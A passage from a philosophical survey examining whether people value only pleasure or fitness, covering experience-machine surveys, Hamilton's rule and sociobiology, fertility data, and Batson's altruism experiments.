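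If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good for Boris, but Rowland did not offer that as an answer. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have picked each life about equally often, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. This seems a good answer.

A harder objection to answer is that Boris gives up no pleasure by living in reality in this story, so even someone who is fairly sure that hedonism is true should choose reality. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is worth 3 units, choosing it adds 0.3 units to the expected value of his life. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem. Because of it, we can't tell from Rowland's 90% how much people value reality or how confident they are that it has any value. But most of Rowland's respondents explained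 that reality matters in itself, and few of them seem to have been hedonists who chose it just in case it had value.

Philosophers have also compared equally pleasant lives without running surveys. Roger Crisp, a hedonist, compares a rich and virtuous life that includes writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries with a life in the machine that feels exactly the same. Shelly Kagan instead describes a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain, and he never finds out. Most people think a man who really had the love and respect would be better off.

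Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement interferes here. Unlike the person in the machine, the real novelist and scientist does something for the world, so we may admire the real life more and mistake this admiration for a belief that the life is better for the person living it. That explanation works less well for the businessman. He might do the same work and treat people equally well whether or not they deceive him, yet we still feel sorry for him when they do.

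### Family and friends

Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's study in 2011 for using small samples of students and giving few details of the procedure. He also thought that nobody filling in a survey can share the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that a calmer judgement may be a better guide to what is good for us. Smith's more interesting objection was that De Brigard had mistaken a reasonable preference for a bias. People who leave the machine lose their friends and their home, and it is not irrational to want to keep them.

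Smith surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries. When leaving the machine meant starting a new life in reality, 71% preferred to stay, compared with 59% in a similar case of De Brigard's. Weijers thinks that Smith's extra emphasis on starting again may explain most of the difference. Smith also tried a version in which the people you know are recreated outside the machine, so that everything would feel the same. But in that version people can choose reality without giving up any happiness, so the freebie problem returns.

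If Smith is right, people in the reversed case want to keep friends who exist only inside the machine. Weijers thinks this helps hedonists, because it would mean that a person can reasonably prefer the life he experiences to a real one. But it does not show that he wants only pleasure. The students who refused Monaco gave up what sounded like a more enjoyable life, and if they did so to keep their friends, they wanted the friends more than the enjoyment.

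Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly. In his new story, you are offered a permanent place in a machine where you would meet no real people, but would seem to meet improved versions of your favourite ones. Of 140 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He then gave another 101 people the same story, but added that all your family and friends have already accepted places in machines of their own, and that you will never have contact with them again. In this group, 68% accepted.

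Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes this to mean that people matter more to us than reality does, and says that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The share who chose reality did fall by nearly half, from 58% to 32%, but this measures how many people chose reality, not how much they valued it. Someone who valued reality at 100 before losing her relationships and 95 afterwards could change her answer if the machine was worth 97 to her.

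The increase also has two possible explanations. A hedonist can say that life outside would be lonelier and therefore less pleasant. A pluralist can say that many people want to be with their actual mothers and friends, and refuse pleasant copies as long as the originals are available. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to offer people new friends in the real world who would make them exactly as happy as the old ones did.

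Weijers also found that, in the first version, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to plug in. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in virtual reality reduced the odds of staying out by about 37%. He warned that some of these patterns may be due to chance, because he tested many possible causes without correcting for the number of tests. The connection with depression makes sense if people weigh reality against happiness, since a depressed person has less happiness to lose by leaving real life.

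### Pleasure without an imaginary life

Nozick's machine provides adventures and friendships as well as pleasure. Smart's electrode operator gets only pleasure, and a more recent experiment tested a similar case. In 2021, Kimberly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gave constant pure pleasure, like a permanent heroin high, with no imaginary world. According to the encyclopedia, only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve.

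Inglis hoped that moral concerns would not affect the answers, since no one in this future would be left out and so no one would have duties to anybody outside. According to the encyclopedia, this is doubtful, because a question about what should happen to everyone sounds like a moral question. Some students may also have thought that the machine would be boring, although boredom is unpleasant and the story rules it out. The comparison with heroin probably made people think of addiction and early death. Still, the answers suggest that people find a machine more attractive if it offers an imaginary life than if it offers only pleasure, which is strange if they want the imaginary life only for the pleasure.

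De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that psychological biases may explain why people refuse to plug in, and adds risk aversion to his earlier explanation. He also discusses people who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world. But Second Life is very different from Nozick's tank, because its users know where they are, can log off, and meet many figures controlled by real people.

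### What is left of Nozick's argument

Nozick's critics are right that the original 84% doesn't measure how much people value reality. Weijers lowered the figure to about 45% by changing who was choosing and what they were used to, and neither change should matter if people are simply weighing reality against pleasure. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from bias, because some of it may come from loyalty to particular people, as Smith argued, and none of the experiments completely separates the two.

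This weakens the argument about worth the most, because its first step was that the vast majority of reasonable people would refuse, and people split evenly over Boris. Comparisons between equally pleasant lives produce much more agreement, but because of the freebie problem they show only that people suspect reality may be worth something. Even that suspicion is awkward for hedonists, who have to say that reality is worth nothing at all. Some of them try to explain the suspicion away, for example by its evolutionary origin.

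The argument about motives needs far less agreement, because motivational hedonism is false if even one person knowingly gives up pleasure for something other than pleasure. In Weijers's final version of the Boris story, about 45% of the students thought that Boris would do better to choose the less pleasant life. They were judging what was best for a stranger, not making a sacrifice themselves, and some of them no doubt misread the story. But it would be surprising if all of them did, or if nobody who holds this view about Boris would ever act on it in their own life.

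## Genes, motives and the claim that we live to reproduce, 1964 to the present

Many people would refuse the experience machine because they don't want to lose their children, parents and friends. In the 1960s biologists found a new explanation for such attachments, and some of them later claimed that everything we value comes down to reproduction.

### Hamilton's arithmetic

Worker bees help their queen breed but have few or no offspring themselves, which is puzzling if selection favours animals that reproduce. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such behaviour could evolve. A helper's relatives are likely to carry copies of the helper's genes, so a gene for helping can spread through those relatives' offspring.

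Suppose a rare gene inclines women to help their sisters. A woman with one copy gives up a child she would otherwise have had, and her help allows her sister to raise three more. The child she gives up would have had a one in two chance of inheriting the gene. Her sister has a one in two chance of carrying it too, so each of the three extra children has a one in four chance. The average change in the number of copies is

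3 × ¼ − 1 × ½ = +¼

and the gene becomes more common. Hamilton's rule, rb > c, gives the same answer more quickly. For full sisters r is one half, so rb is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1. For first cousins r is one eighth, so rb is only 0.375 and selection works against helping. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, which is exactly where the costs and benefits balance.

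The rule also helps explain why parents do more for small children than small children do for them. Relatedness is one half in both directions, but a meal that makes little difference to a healthy adult may keep a baby alive, so b is much larger when the parent feeds the child.

After Hamilton, love within a family could be seen as a way of protecting one's own genes. Richard Dawkins, another British biologist, popularised this view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he called organisms "survival machines" for their genes. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected in the same year that many peoples have no words for fractions, so they could hardly work out that a cousin should count for an eighth as much as they do. Dawkins replied that people need not do the calculation to act in line with it, just as a snail grows a shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms.

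Dawkins was right that people can behave as Hamilton's rule predicts without doing any sums, and for the same reason, the rule doesn't describe what anyone is trying to do.

### Morality and reproductive interests

In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the zoologist Richard Alexander argues that people's interests are ultimately reproductive and that moral systems exist because these interests conflict. Close relatives have a reason to help each other even without moral rules, because they share many of their genes. Among other people, moral rules make cooperation possible, partly through what Alexander calls indirect reciprocity. If Ann helps Ben and Carol sees it, Carol may later choose Ann as a partner because Ann seems trustworthy.

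Alexander responds to the apparent counterexample of giving blood to strangers by arguing that donors give up very little, and that people tend to think better of someone who casually mentions having just donated.

Some donors never tell anyone about their gifts. Alexander could say that their generosity evolved in small groups where secrets were hard to keep, and he may be right. That would explain why generous people exist, but not what a donor who keeps quiet wants.

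Alexander was trying to explain moral behaviour and didn't offer reproduction as the standard of right and wrong. The Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson came closer. In *On Human Nature* (1978), he writes that morality has no demonstrable ultimate function except to keep human genetic material intact, and he proposes the survival of the human gene pool as a "cardinal value".

Wilson chose the whole gene pool because nobody's combination of genes lasts long. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so a person has on average only 1/1,024 of their genes from any one ancestor ten generations back. Wilson thought that people who understood this would care less about their own line and more about the species. He also wanted to preserve the diversity of the gene pool, and he suggested universal human rights as a further primary value. He based these rights on our being mammals, who mostly pursue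 our own reproductive success and that of our close kin, and said that a rational ant would consider individual freedom evil.

Hamilton's rule does not support Wilson's cardinal value, the preservation of the human gene pool. Selection can favour a gene that spreads at the expense of other genes in the pool, and it does not generally make individuals sacrifice themselves for the species. So someone who wants to preserve the human gene pool has adopted a moral aim that she needs a reason for, and is not simply acting as she evolved to act.

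The philosopher Philip Kitcher tested this aim with an extreme case in *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics* (1993). Suppose that after a catastrophe the gene pool will survive only if two particular people have a child, and one of them refuses. If the survival of the gene pool comes before everything else, the other person should use force. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Wilson could answer that human rights forbid it, but then the gene pool's survival is one value among several, and we need some way of weighing it against the others.

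Kitcher thought that biology could inform ethics. If biologists discover that marriages between cousins make certain diseases more likely, people who already care about their children's health learn something about what to do. But he argued against Wilson that no discovery about our genes could establish what we should care about in the first place. In *Vaulting Ambition* (1985), he had praised evolutionary work on other animals while arguing that popular claims about human nature rested on much weaker evidence.

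### Richards's defence

Robert J. Richards, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, thought that evolutionary ethics could meet objections of this kind. In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986) he argues roughly as follows:

1. Selection among families and communities has made human beings want to act for the good of their community.
2. Acting out of this concern is what people mean by acting morally.
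3. So human beings ought to act for the good of their community.

The conclusion contains an "ought", but the premises seem to contain only facts. Richards replies that we make such inferences all the time. When we see lightning, we say there ought to be thunder, because we know what causes thunder. He argues that evolution has similarly put the causes of moral behaviour in place.

But someone who says there ought to be thunder is making a prediction. If no thunder comes, she was wrong about the weather, and nobody has done anything bad. If a man cares nothing for his community, the premises give us a reason to be surprised, but Richards needs them to give us a reason to blame the man.

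The argument also seems to prove too much. Selection has probably made people inclined to take revenge, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. Richards can fairly answer that revenge is not what people mean by morality, but then the second premise, about the meaning of "moral", separates the good inclinations from the bad ones, and the account of selection doesn't help. The philosopher Alan Gewirth complained in the same year that evolutionary ethics was not specific enough. The phrase "the good of the community" is an example, because people who persecute a minority often believe they are acting for the community's good.

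Even if Richards were right, he would not have reduced value to fitness. He thinks people have evolved to care about the community for its own sake, and he admires them for it.

### Particular desires

In the 1980s and early 1990s, several evolutionary writers attacked the idea that people strive to reproduce as much as they can. Donald Symons, an anthropologist in California, pointed out that if this were true, men in modern societies would compete fiercely for the chance to donate to sperm banks, and the banks would have to stop their male staff from secretly adding their own sperm.

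A few men do behave rather like this. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, who had fathered at least 550 children, to stop donating sperm. Such cases show that a man can set out to have an enormous number of children, whatever his reasons. But they are very rare, even though donating sperm takes little effort compared with raising a child.

Symons concluded that selection had given people particular desires, such as those for sex, food and status, but no general desire for fitness. John Tooby, an anthropologist, and Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, developed the idea in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They argue that nothing could have guided an animal towards fitness as such. An animal choosing between two fruits can't observe how many great-grandchildren each will bring, and what helps a young male may harm an old female. Animals can only respond to things they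 can detect, such as sweetness or a baby's cry, that were associated with reproductive success in the past. Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers.

This explains why no animal has a general desire for fitness. It explains less well why people don't want as many children as possible, since our ancestors could count children. Perhaps selection never had to produce such a desire, because before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and loved their babies would have had children whether or not they wanted many.

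The way people recognise their siblings is good evidence for Tooby and Cosmides's view. In 1971 the Israeli sociologist Joseph Shepher published a study of 2,769 marriages among people who grew up on kibbutzim, where unrelated children lived together in small groups. He found no marriage between two people who had been together continuously from birth to age six. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported that people who had seen their mother caring for a newborn sibling did more for that sibling and felt more disgust at the idea of sex with them. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and for them the effects depended on how many years they had lived with the older one. These cues had an effect even when they conflicted with people's beliefs about how they were related.

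Hamilton's rule may well explain why people love their brothers and sisters, but the trigger for that love is a shared childhood. Someone can therefore feel it fully for an adopted sister and perhaps not at all for a full sister they first meet at forty.

Yudkowsky applies the same point to food in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce and valuable. Today they lead people to eat ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. He claims that someone deliberately maximizing fitness would eat a cookie only if she were starving. This is an exaggeration, since sharing cookies is a good way to make friends. He also traces a chain from wanting chocolate to eating it, gaining weight, getting fewer dates and having fewer children, even though these taste buds became common because they helped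 our ancestors have more children.

Yudkowsky compares a taste bud to a screwdriver to distinguish function from desire. A screwdriver's designer had a purpose in mind, but the tool doesn't change shape to fit the wrong kind of screw, and a child may use it as a chisel. Taste buds have no designer. They exist because many generations of ancestors liked sugar, ate fruit and reproduced. He also rejects the suggestion that people do whatever would have spread their genes in the Stone Age, because nobody asks what that would be, and the chocolate people eat now didn't exist then.

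A critic could object that this confuses two levels of explanation, but the objection relies on a flawed comparison with chess programs. A chess program only executes instructions, the critic would say, yet it is still trying to win. Organisms might likewise maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations, and modern people would simply have false expectations, like a program that misjudges a position. But a chess program calculates how good each position is for winning, and it plays better when it gets better information. A woman who learns that a third child would raise her fitness usually doesn't take this as a reason to have one. If "expected fitness" covers her decision as well, then saying that she maximizes it gives no information about what she wants.

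### Status and family size

Fertility rates provide a more systematic test. In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children each on average. According to the 2024 edition of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, the figure was 3.3 in 1990 and is now about 2.3. More than half of all countries and areas are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself, and nearly a fifth of the total, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4.

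Poverty can't explain this, since most of the countries with the lowest fertility are fairly rich. Daniel Vining reviewed the evidence in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) and found that within modern urban societies, too, people with more wealth, success and measured ability generally had fewer children. The exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had most often cited this generation to support their theory. Vining called the general pattern the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

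The pattern has many exceptions. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes studies of small-scale societies in which richer people, especially richer men, have more children. Studies of people who depend more on markets often find no connection, or find that richer people have fewer children. Even where richer people do have more children, this does not show that people want as many children as possible, since richer people also have more of many other things.

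Vining's evidence leaves open an obvious defence. A couple with two healthy, educated children may end up with more descendants than a couple with six neglected ones. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that maximizing reproductive success does not always mean maximizing births. Testing this defence requires counting grandchildren and later generations.

Hillard Kaplan, an anthropologist at the University of New Mexico, and his colleagues studied more than 7,000 men in Albuquerque and published the results in 1995. The men with the largest families, more than twelve children, had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Children from large families tended to get less education and earn less, but this did not lead them to have fewer children of their own. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) concluded that there is considerable evidence that people in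 modern societies do not maximize fitness through their decisions about having children.

The Albuquerque study included only men, and they were not a random sample. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish records to run a much better test in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They traced the descendants of 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929 up to the end of 2009, by which time some of the original group had great-great-grandchildren.

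The researchers estimated each person's long-term fitness by looking at every descendant's chances of having more children. They multiplied the number of children each descendant could still expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the original person. Suppose a woman has two children, who will have no more, and four young grandchildren, who can expect 1.8 children each. A grandchild's relatedness is one quarter, so her score is

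4 × 1.8 × ¼ = 1.8

A neighbour with one child and two such grandchildren scores 0.9.

Goodman and colleagues found that the score rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, even for the largest families, with a correlation of 0.84. If smaller families led to more descendants in the long run, people with a moderate number of children should have scored highest. But the people in the study had only 1.7 children on average, or 2.3 excluding those who had none.

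Small families did have other advantages. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, people from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. These benefits were greatest in families that already had high status, and some lasted to the great-grandchildren, but they didn't lead later generations to have more children.

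The study covers one generation from one part of Sweden, and the researchers calculated the scores by assuming that the birth and death rates of 2009 would continue. Healthy or rich parents may also have more children and do more for each of them, which hides the disadvantage of a large family. The researchers adjusted for social position and found the same straight line in families of high and low status, but they can't have adjusted for everything. Even so, their results would have to be very wrong for 1.7 children to be the best number for reproductive fitness.

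The people of Uppsala were therefore not choosing the family sizes that would have maximized their fitness. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) suggest in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* that many educated people wait too long and have fewer children than they wanted. This does not fully explain their small families, because the number they wanted was often only two.

### Fewer children, better placed

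The idea that parents do better with fewer offspring comes from the study of birds. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, trace it to the British ornithologist David Lack, who proposed that the number of eggs birds lay matches the number of chicks they can raise. He tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If he was right, parents with their original number should raise more survivors than parents with extra chicks or fewer. Later experiments gave mixed results. Kestrels with extra chicks, for instance, raise more of them that season but are then less likely to survive and breed again.

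In human populations without modern medicine, children from large families often have a greater risk of dying. But according to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, only one study has found that the parents with the most births had fewer surviving children. In other studies, each extra birth increased the number of surviving children, but by less each time. Large families may also raise the risk of death less than it appears, because parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so deaths can also lead to more births.

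The best evidence for the defence comes from early Quebec. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (2014) uses genealogical records of nearly half a million people from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries and finds that moderately fertile settlers had the most descendants after four generations. So having fewer children may sometimes have led to more descendants in the long run. But the settlers lived in a colony with high death rates and plenty of land, and a moderate family for them would be very large today. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that in modern Sweden, having fewer children raised the descendants' social position without raising their numbers.

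### A psychology made for other conditions

Kaplan and colleagues offer a better explanation, that people are using an old psychology in new conditions. For most of human history, people lived by hunting and gathering. Children needed to be fed for many years while they learned difficult skills, so selection favoured parents who noticed how much their children would gain from further help and adjusted their effort to match. Nearly all wealth was food, and women who ate better became pregnant more easily, so wealthier parents had more children without having to decide to.

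Money broke this connection, because a rise in salary has little effect on a well-fed woman's fertility and she can spend the money on school fees, a house or a holiday. Higher wages for educated people also make it worthwhile to keep investing in each child and to delay having the first. Effective contraception lets people have the small families they want. On this account, our concern for our children's success used to increase the number of our descendants and now reduces it.

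The change may have started long before contraception. Kaplan and Lancaster report suggestive evidence that men in some herding societies marry fewer wives than they could afford, so that each of their children will inherit more animals. They think this may be the first time in history that people had fewer descendants than they could have had. Their evidence suggests that inherited wealth can make people want smaller families even without schools or the pill.

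The explanation in terms of new conditions is plausible but a little too easy to use, because one can credit adaptations whenever people's behaviour raises their fitness and blame the modern world whenever it doesn't. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out that behavioural ecologists used to assume that people in industrial societies don't maximize fitness, which may partly explain why they studied such people so little. Kaplan's version avoids this problem because it makes further predictions, for example about which parents will cut their family size most when education becomes more valuable.

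It assumes that parents care about their children's success, and still care when that success no longer increases the number of their descendants. So even if it succeeded, it would not support the view that people want to pass on their genes.

### Values that spread without children

People also learn values from each other. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* distinguishes explanations of how low fertility begins, spreads and persists. In 1985, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson suggested that a preference for small families could spread because people who delay having children have more time to become teachers, managers and officials, whom others imitate.

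Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 adults believe in small families and have one child per couple, or 50 children. The other 900 have 2.2 children per couple, or 990 in all. If every child adopted its parents' view, the share of believers would fall from 10% to less than 5%. But if one in ten of the 990 picked up the belief from an admired teacher, 149 people in the next generation would hold it, or more than 14%.

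Relatives may slow the process down. They have more reason than colleagues to encourage someone to have children, because the children will carry some of the relatives' genes. Some researchers therefore think that people who move to cities and spend less time with their families hear less of this encouragement and gradually come to regard smaller families as normal.

Cultural selection is a problem for the claim that every human value exists because it raised our ancestors' inclusive fitness. In the imaginary town, the belief in small families spreads even though it lowers the fitness of the people who hold it. A defender of the claim can reply that the ability to learn from admired people evolved because it was useful on average. That is probably true, but it explains why people can acquire values from their teachers, not why they acquired this one.

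### Soares's offer

Statistics about families can't show what a particular person cares about. In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, suggested some ways of finding out, as part of an argument about how AI systems might turn out. He asks readers to imagine someone offering to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a more efficient mechanism for finding food and safe places to live. If the change would make them less attractive to partners, the offer includes a boost in attractiveness that exactly compensates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Soares wouldn't, and he doubts that people who refuse are thinking about their descendants.

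In his most extreme offer, you die now and something made of your atoms replaces you. It then does everything those atoms can do to maximize the inclusive fitness of your genes. If you ultimately wanted only to pass on your genes, this would be almost the best offer anyone could make you. Most people would presumably be horrified by it.

They might just be afraid of dying, or they might not believe that the replacement would work. The experience machine raised similar problems. But many parents say they would die to save their children, and some have, so fear of death can't be the whole explanation. We can also change the example so that nobody dies. Soares asks whether you would object if your children could move from biological bodies to silicon. You might have many worries about this, but few people would think that nearly everything valuable about their children had disappeared with the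 DNA.

Soares considers the objection that evolution would already have made any small change in our psychology that greatly increased our fitness. If so, there may be no simple way to turn a person into a much better reproducer, and his first offer is unrealistic. But that would show at most that people's desires served fitness about as well as any similar desires could have, not that people want to maximize fitness. The evidence from Albuquerque and Uppsala suggests that people's desires no longer serve fitness that well.

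Many people do care about having children more than about anything else. Raising a child usually satisfies this desire and increases fitness too, so it is easy to confuse the two. But a couple who adopt an unrelated baby and feel that their family is complete have satisfied the desire without increasing their fitness.

### Hanson on values that will not last

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that many modern values are not adaptive and thinks they will disappear for that reason. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and other essays, he argues that selection used to keep cultures roughly suited to their conditions. When there were thousands of small cultures, those with harmful customs starved, lost wars or joined more successful neighbours. In the last few centuries, most cultures have merged into a few very large ones, which change their values quickly and rarely die out. He compares the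 result to genetic drift, in which a population's genes change at random because selection is too weak to control them.

Falling fertility is Hanson's main example. If it continues, he expects populations to shrink and innovation to slow, until insular groups that still have large families take over. He often mentions the Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 13 million in a century and 400 million in two.

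Such a forecast depends on Amish children staying Amish, as most now do, and on the Amish still having large families once they are too numerous to live as a small minority in a rich country that supplies doctors, customers and an army. The imaginary town shows that a low-fertility culture can grow for a long time by recruiting other people's children, but only until nobody is left to recruit. After that, unless its birth rate rises, Hanson's basic point holds, whoever the successors turn out to be.

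Even if he is right, and hardly anyone values women's education, individual freedom or modern art in 300 years, these things could still be worth having now. If a cruel people conquered a peaceful one and it disappeared, few would conclude that peace had been a mistake. Someone could define "good" as "likely to last", but Moore's open question applies to this definition too. If nothing that disappears is worth having, no human value is, since the species will presumably die out one day.

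Hanson's argument does give people a practical reason to care about survival. A woman who wants girls to go to school in the twenty-fourth century needs people then to want the same, so she may have to ask whether her society can combine education with larger families, perhaps through cheaper childcare or shorter degrees. She values her society's survival as a means to keeping girls in school. If her society could last only by ending girls' education, her concern for education would give her no reason to choose survival, because the surviving society would not have the value she wanted to preserve.

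## Whether evolution made us want only pleasure, 1981 to the present

Although selection did not give people a general desire to pass on their genes, it might have given them a general desire for pleasure and made food, sex, status and healthy children pleasant. Motivational hedonism would then be true, and the father who sits up with his sick daughter would ultimately be trying to feel better. Alternatively, people may have several ultimate desires, including some for other people's welfare. Butler had argued for this by reflecting on ordinary passions such as hunger and revenge. Since 1981, psychologists, philosophers and economists have looked for other kinds of evidence.

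### Elaine and the electric shocks

Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and his colleagues tried to separate the wish to help someone from the wish to stop feeling upset about them. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), 44 female students each watched another student, Elaine, on what seemed to be closed-circuit television as she tried to do a task while getting electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working for the experimenters, who had recorded the scene in advance. After her second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant then suggested that the student watching might take her place.

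A student who only wanted to stop feeling upset could do so by taking the shocks or by leaving. The experimenters therefore told half the students that if they said no, they could go, and told the other half that if they said no, they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary how much sympathy the students felt, the experimenters also showed each one a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled out. Half saw answers much like their own and half saw very different ones, because earlier research suggested that people feel more sympathy for those who resemble them.

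| Share who agreed to take the shocks | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seemed very different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed very similar | 91% | 82% |

The students who had little in common with Elaine behaved as a hedonist would expect. Most of them helped if they would otherwise have to watch, and most left if they could. The students who resembled her helped about as often whether or not they could leave.

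Each group had only eleven students, so 18% means two of them and 91% means ten. With such small numbers, chance could hide a moderate effect of being free to leave, so the repetitions matter. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sympathetic students kept helping in several of these even when escape was easy. But when Batson told students in one experiment that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even many of the sympathetic ones left if they could. Someone can want to help another person for that person's sake and still be unwilling to bear that much pain, so this doesn't show that their sympathy was selfish.

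### Other feelings the students might have wanted to avoid

The students who resembled Elaine may have expected to keep worrying about her after they left, and taken the shocks to avoid that. In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. Sympathetic people helped even when they expected this to be fairly easy.

People might also help others because they fear disapproval. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how Janet felt and others to concentrate on how she put her message across. The students could then offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they refused, because the notes and their replies were in sealed envelopes. Others believed that both Janet and the experimenter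 would know. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had concentrated on her message, whether or not they thought anyone would find out.

People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when nobody else knows they refused. In experiments published in 1988, Batson's group tested whether people help to avoid that guilt. Some people learned that most of those asked before them had refused, which gave them an excuse to refuse too, but sympathetic people mostly still helped. The group also tested whether people help to feel pleased with themselves. If they do, they should be disappointed when someone else solves the problem first, but sympathetic people were about as pleased as when they had solved it themselves.

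In the most direct test of hedonism, in 1987, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues gave people a fake drug and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that nothing they did would cheer them up. Sympathetic people who had taken it helped less, as a hedonist would predict. David Schroeder and others used the same method a year later and found little sign of this effect, so the two results together don't settle much.

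Cialdini later proposed that sympathy makes people feel at one with the victim, so that helping her is a way of helping themselves. He measured this by asking people to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and by asking whether they would use the word "we" for themselves and the victim. But someone who saves for old age is helping herself because she will be the same person when she is old. Choosing overlapping circles doesn't show that people believe they are the same person as the victim. When Batson's group corrected what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's method, sympathy again clearly predicted helping.

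Many people believe that God sees what they do, even when they reply in a sealed envelope. Experiments that protect people from human disapproval therefore don't rule out a fear of divine punishment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Batson examined religious people's motives in 1989. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) report that helping by people with one common religious outlook was consistent with altruism, though other explanations remained possible.

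Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argued that sympathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's benefit. By 2011 Batson thought that no known selfish explanation, or combination of them, could account for all the experimental results. His view is reasonable but not conclusive, because each experiment rules out one selfish motive and someone can always suggest another. The basic link between sympathy and helping seems secure, since a 2018 online study of 680 people confirmed it after many other findings in psychology had failed to replicate. But the link alone doesn't show why sympathetic people help.

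Refuting hedonism is easier than proving altruism. A student who took Elaine's place because she thought she ought to, not for Elaine's sake, would not be an altruist on the usual definition. But if she ultimately wanted to do her duty, she would still be a counterexample to hedonism. So would someone who helped from habit, with no further aim, much like the man in Darwin's example who rushes into a fire without hesitating.

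Very young children seem less likely than adults to have hidden aims. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of eighteen months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped. They will leave a new toy to help, without a reward, and rewards may make them less willing to help later. They may have enjoyed praise for helping in the past, but they probably aren't managing their reputations.

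### Parents who care and parents who want relief

Sober and Wilson doubted that experiments could settle the matter, because they thought someone could always invent an internal reward, such as a good feeling, to explain apparent altruism (Brunero 2002, *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*). In *Unto Others* (1998), they therefore asked which motives selection would have favoured.

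They concentrated on parents, because almost nobody doubts that selection favoured looking after one's children. They compared three sets of motives that could lead a father to look after his daughter. He could want her to be well as an end in itself. He could want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when she is well and bad when she is ill. Or he could have both motives.

Selection can favour a design only if it appears in the population, and it tends to favour designs that use less energy and work more reliably. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that altruistic fathers were less likely to appear than hedonistic ones or needed more energy, and they argued that altruistic motives would be more reliable.

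*Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich 2006) distinguishes four arguments for this. Two concern the link between the hedonistic father's beliefs and his feelings. He might sometimes learn that his daughter is ill and not feel bad, and then he would do nothing. He must also feel bad enough for his concern to outweigh the pleasure of eating ice cream or having his temples massaged. An altruistic father doesn't need any of these feelings to act.

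Stich replies that selection has solved such problems before. A person who sees a tiger on the path could have an ultimate desire to get away from tigers, but people have fear instead, and that fear has to be much stronger than the fear of stubbing a toe while running. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that altruistic fathers face the same difficulty. They also have ultimate desires for food, sleep and other things, so something has to make the desire to help strong enough to outweigh the others.

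Sober and Wilson's third argument is that two motives are more reliable than one. If each motive would make the father help on nine out of ten occasions when his daughter needs it, and the two fail independently, he will neglect her only once in a hundred times instead of once in ten. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks, which is presumably why people have only one heart and one liver. Nobody has shown that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks. The objection seems fair, though the drawbacks of a second motive may be much smaller than those of a second heart.

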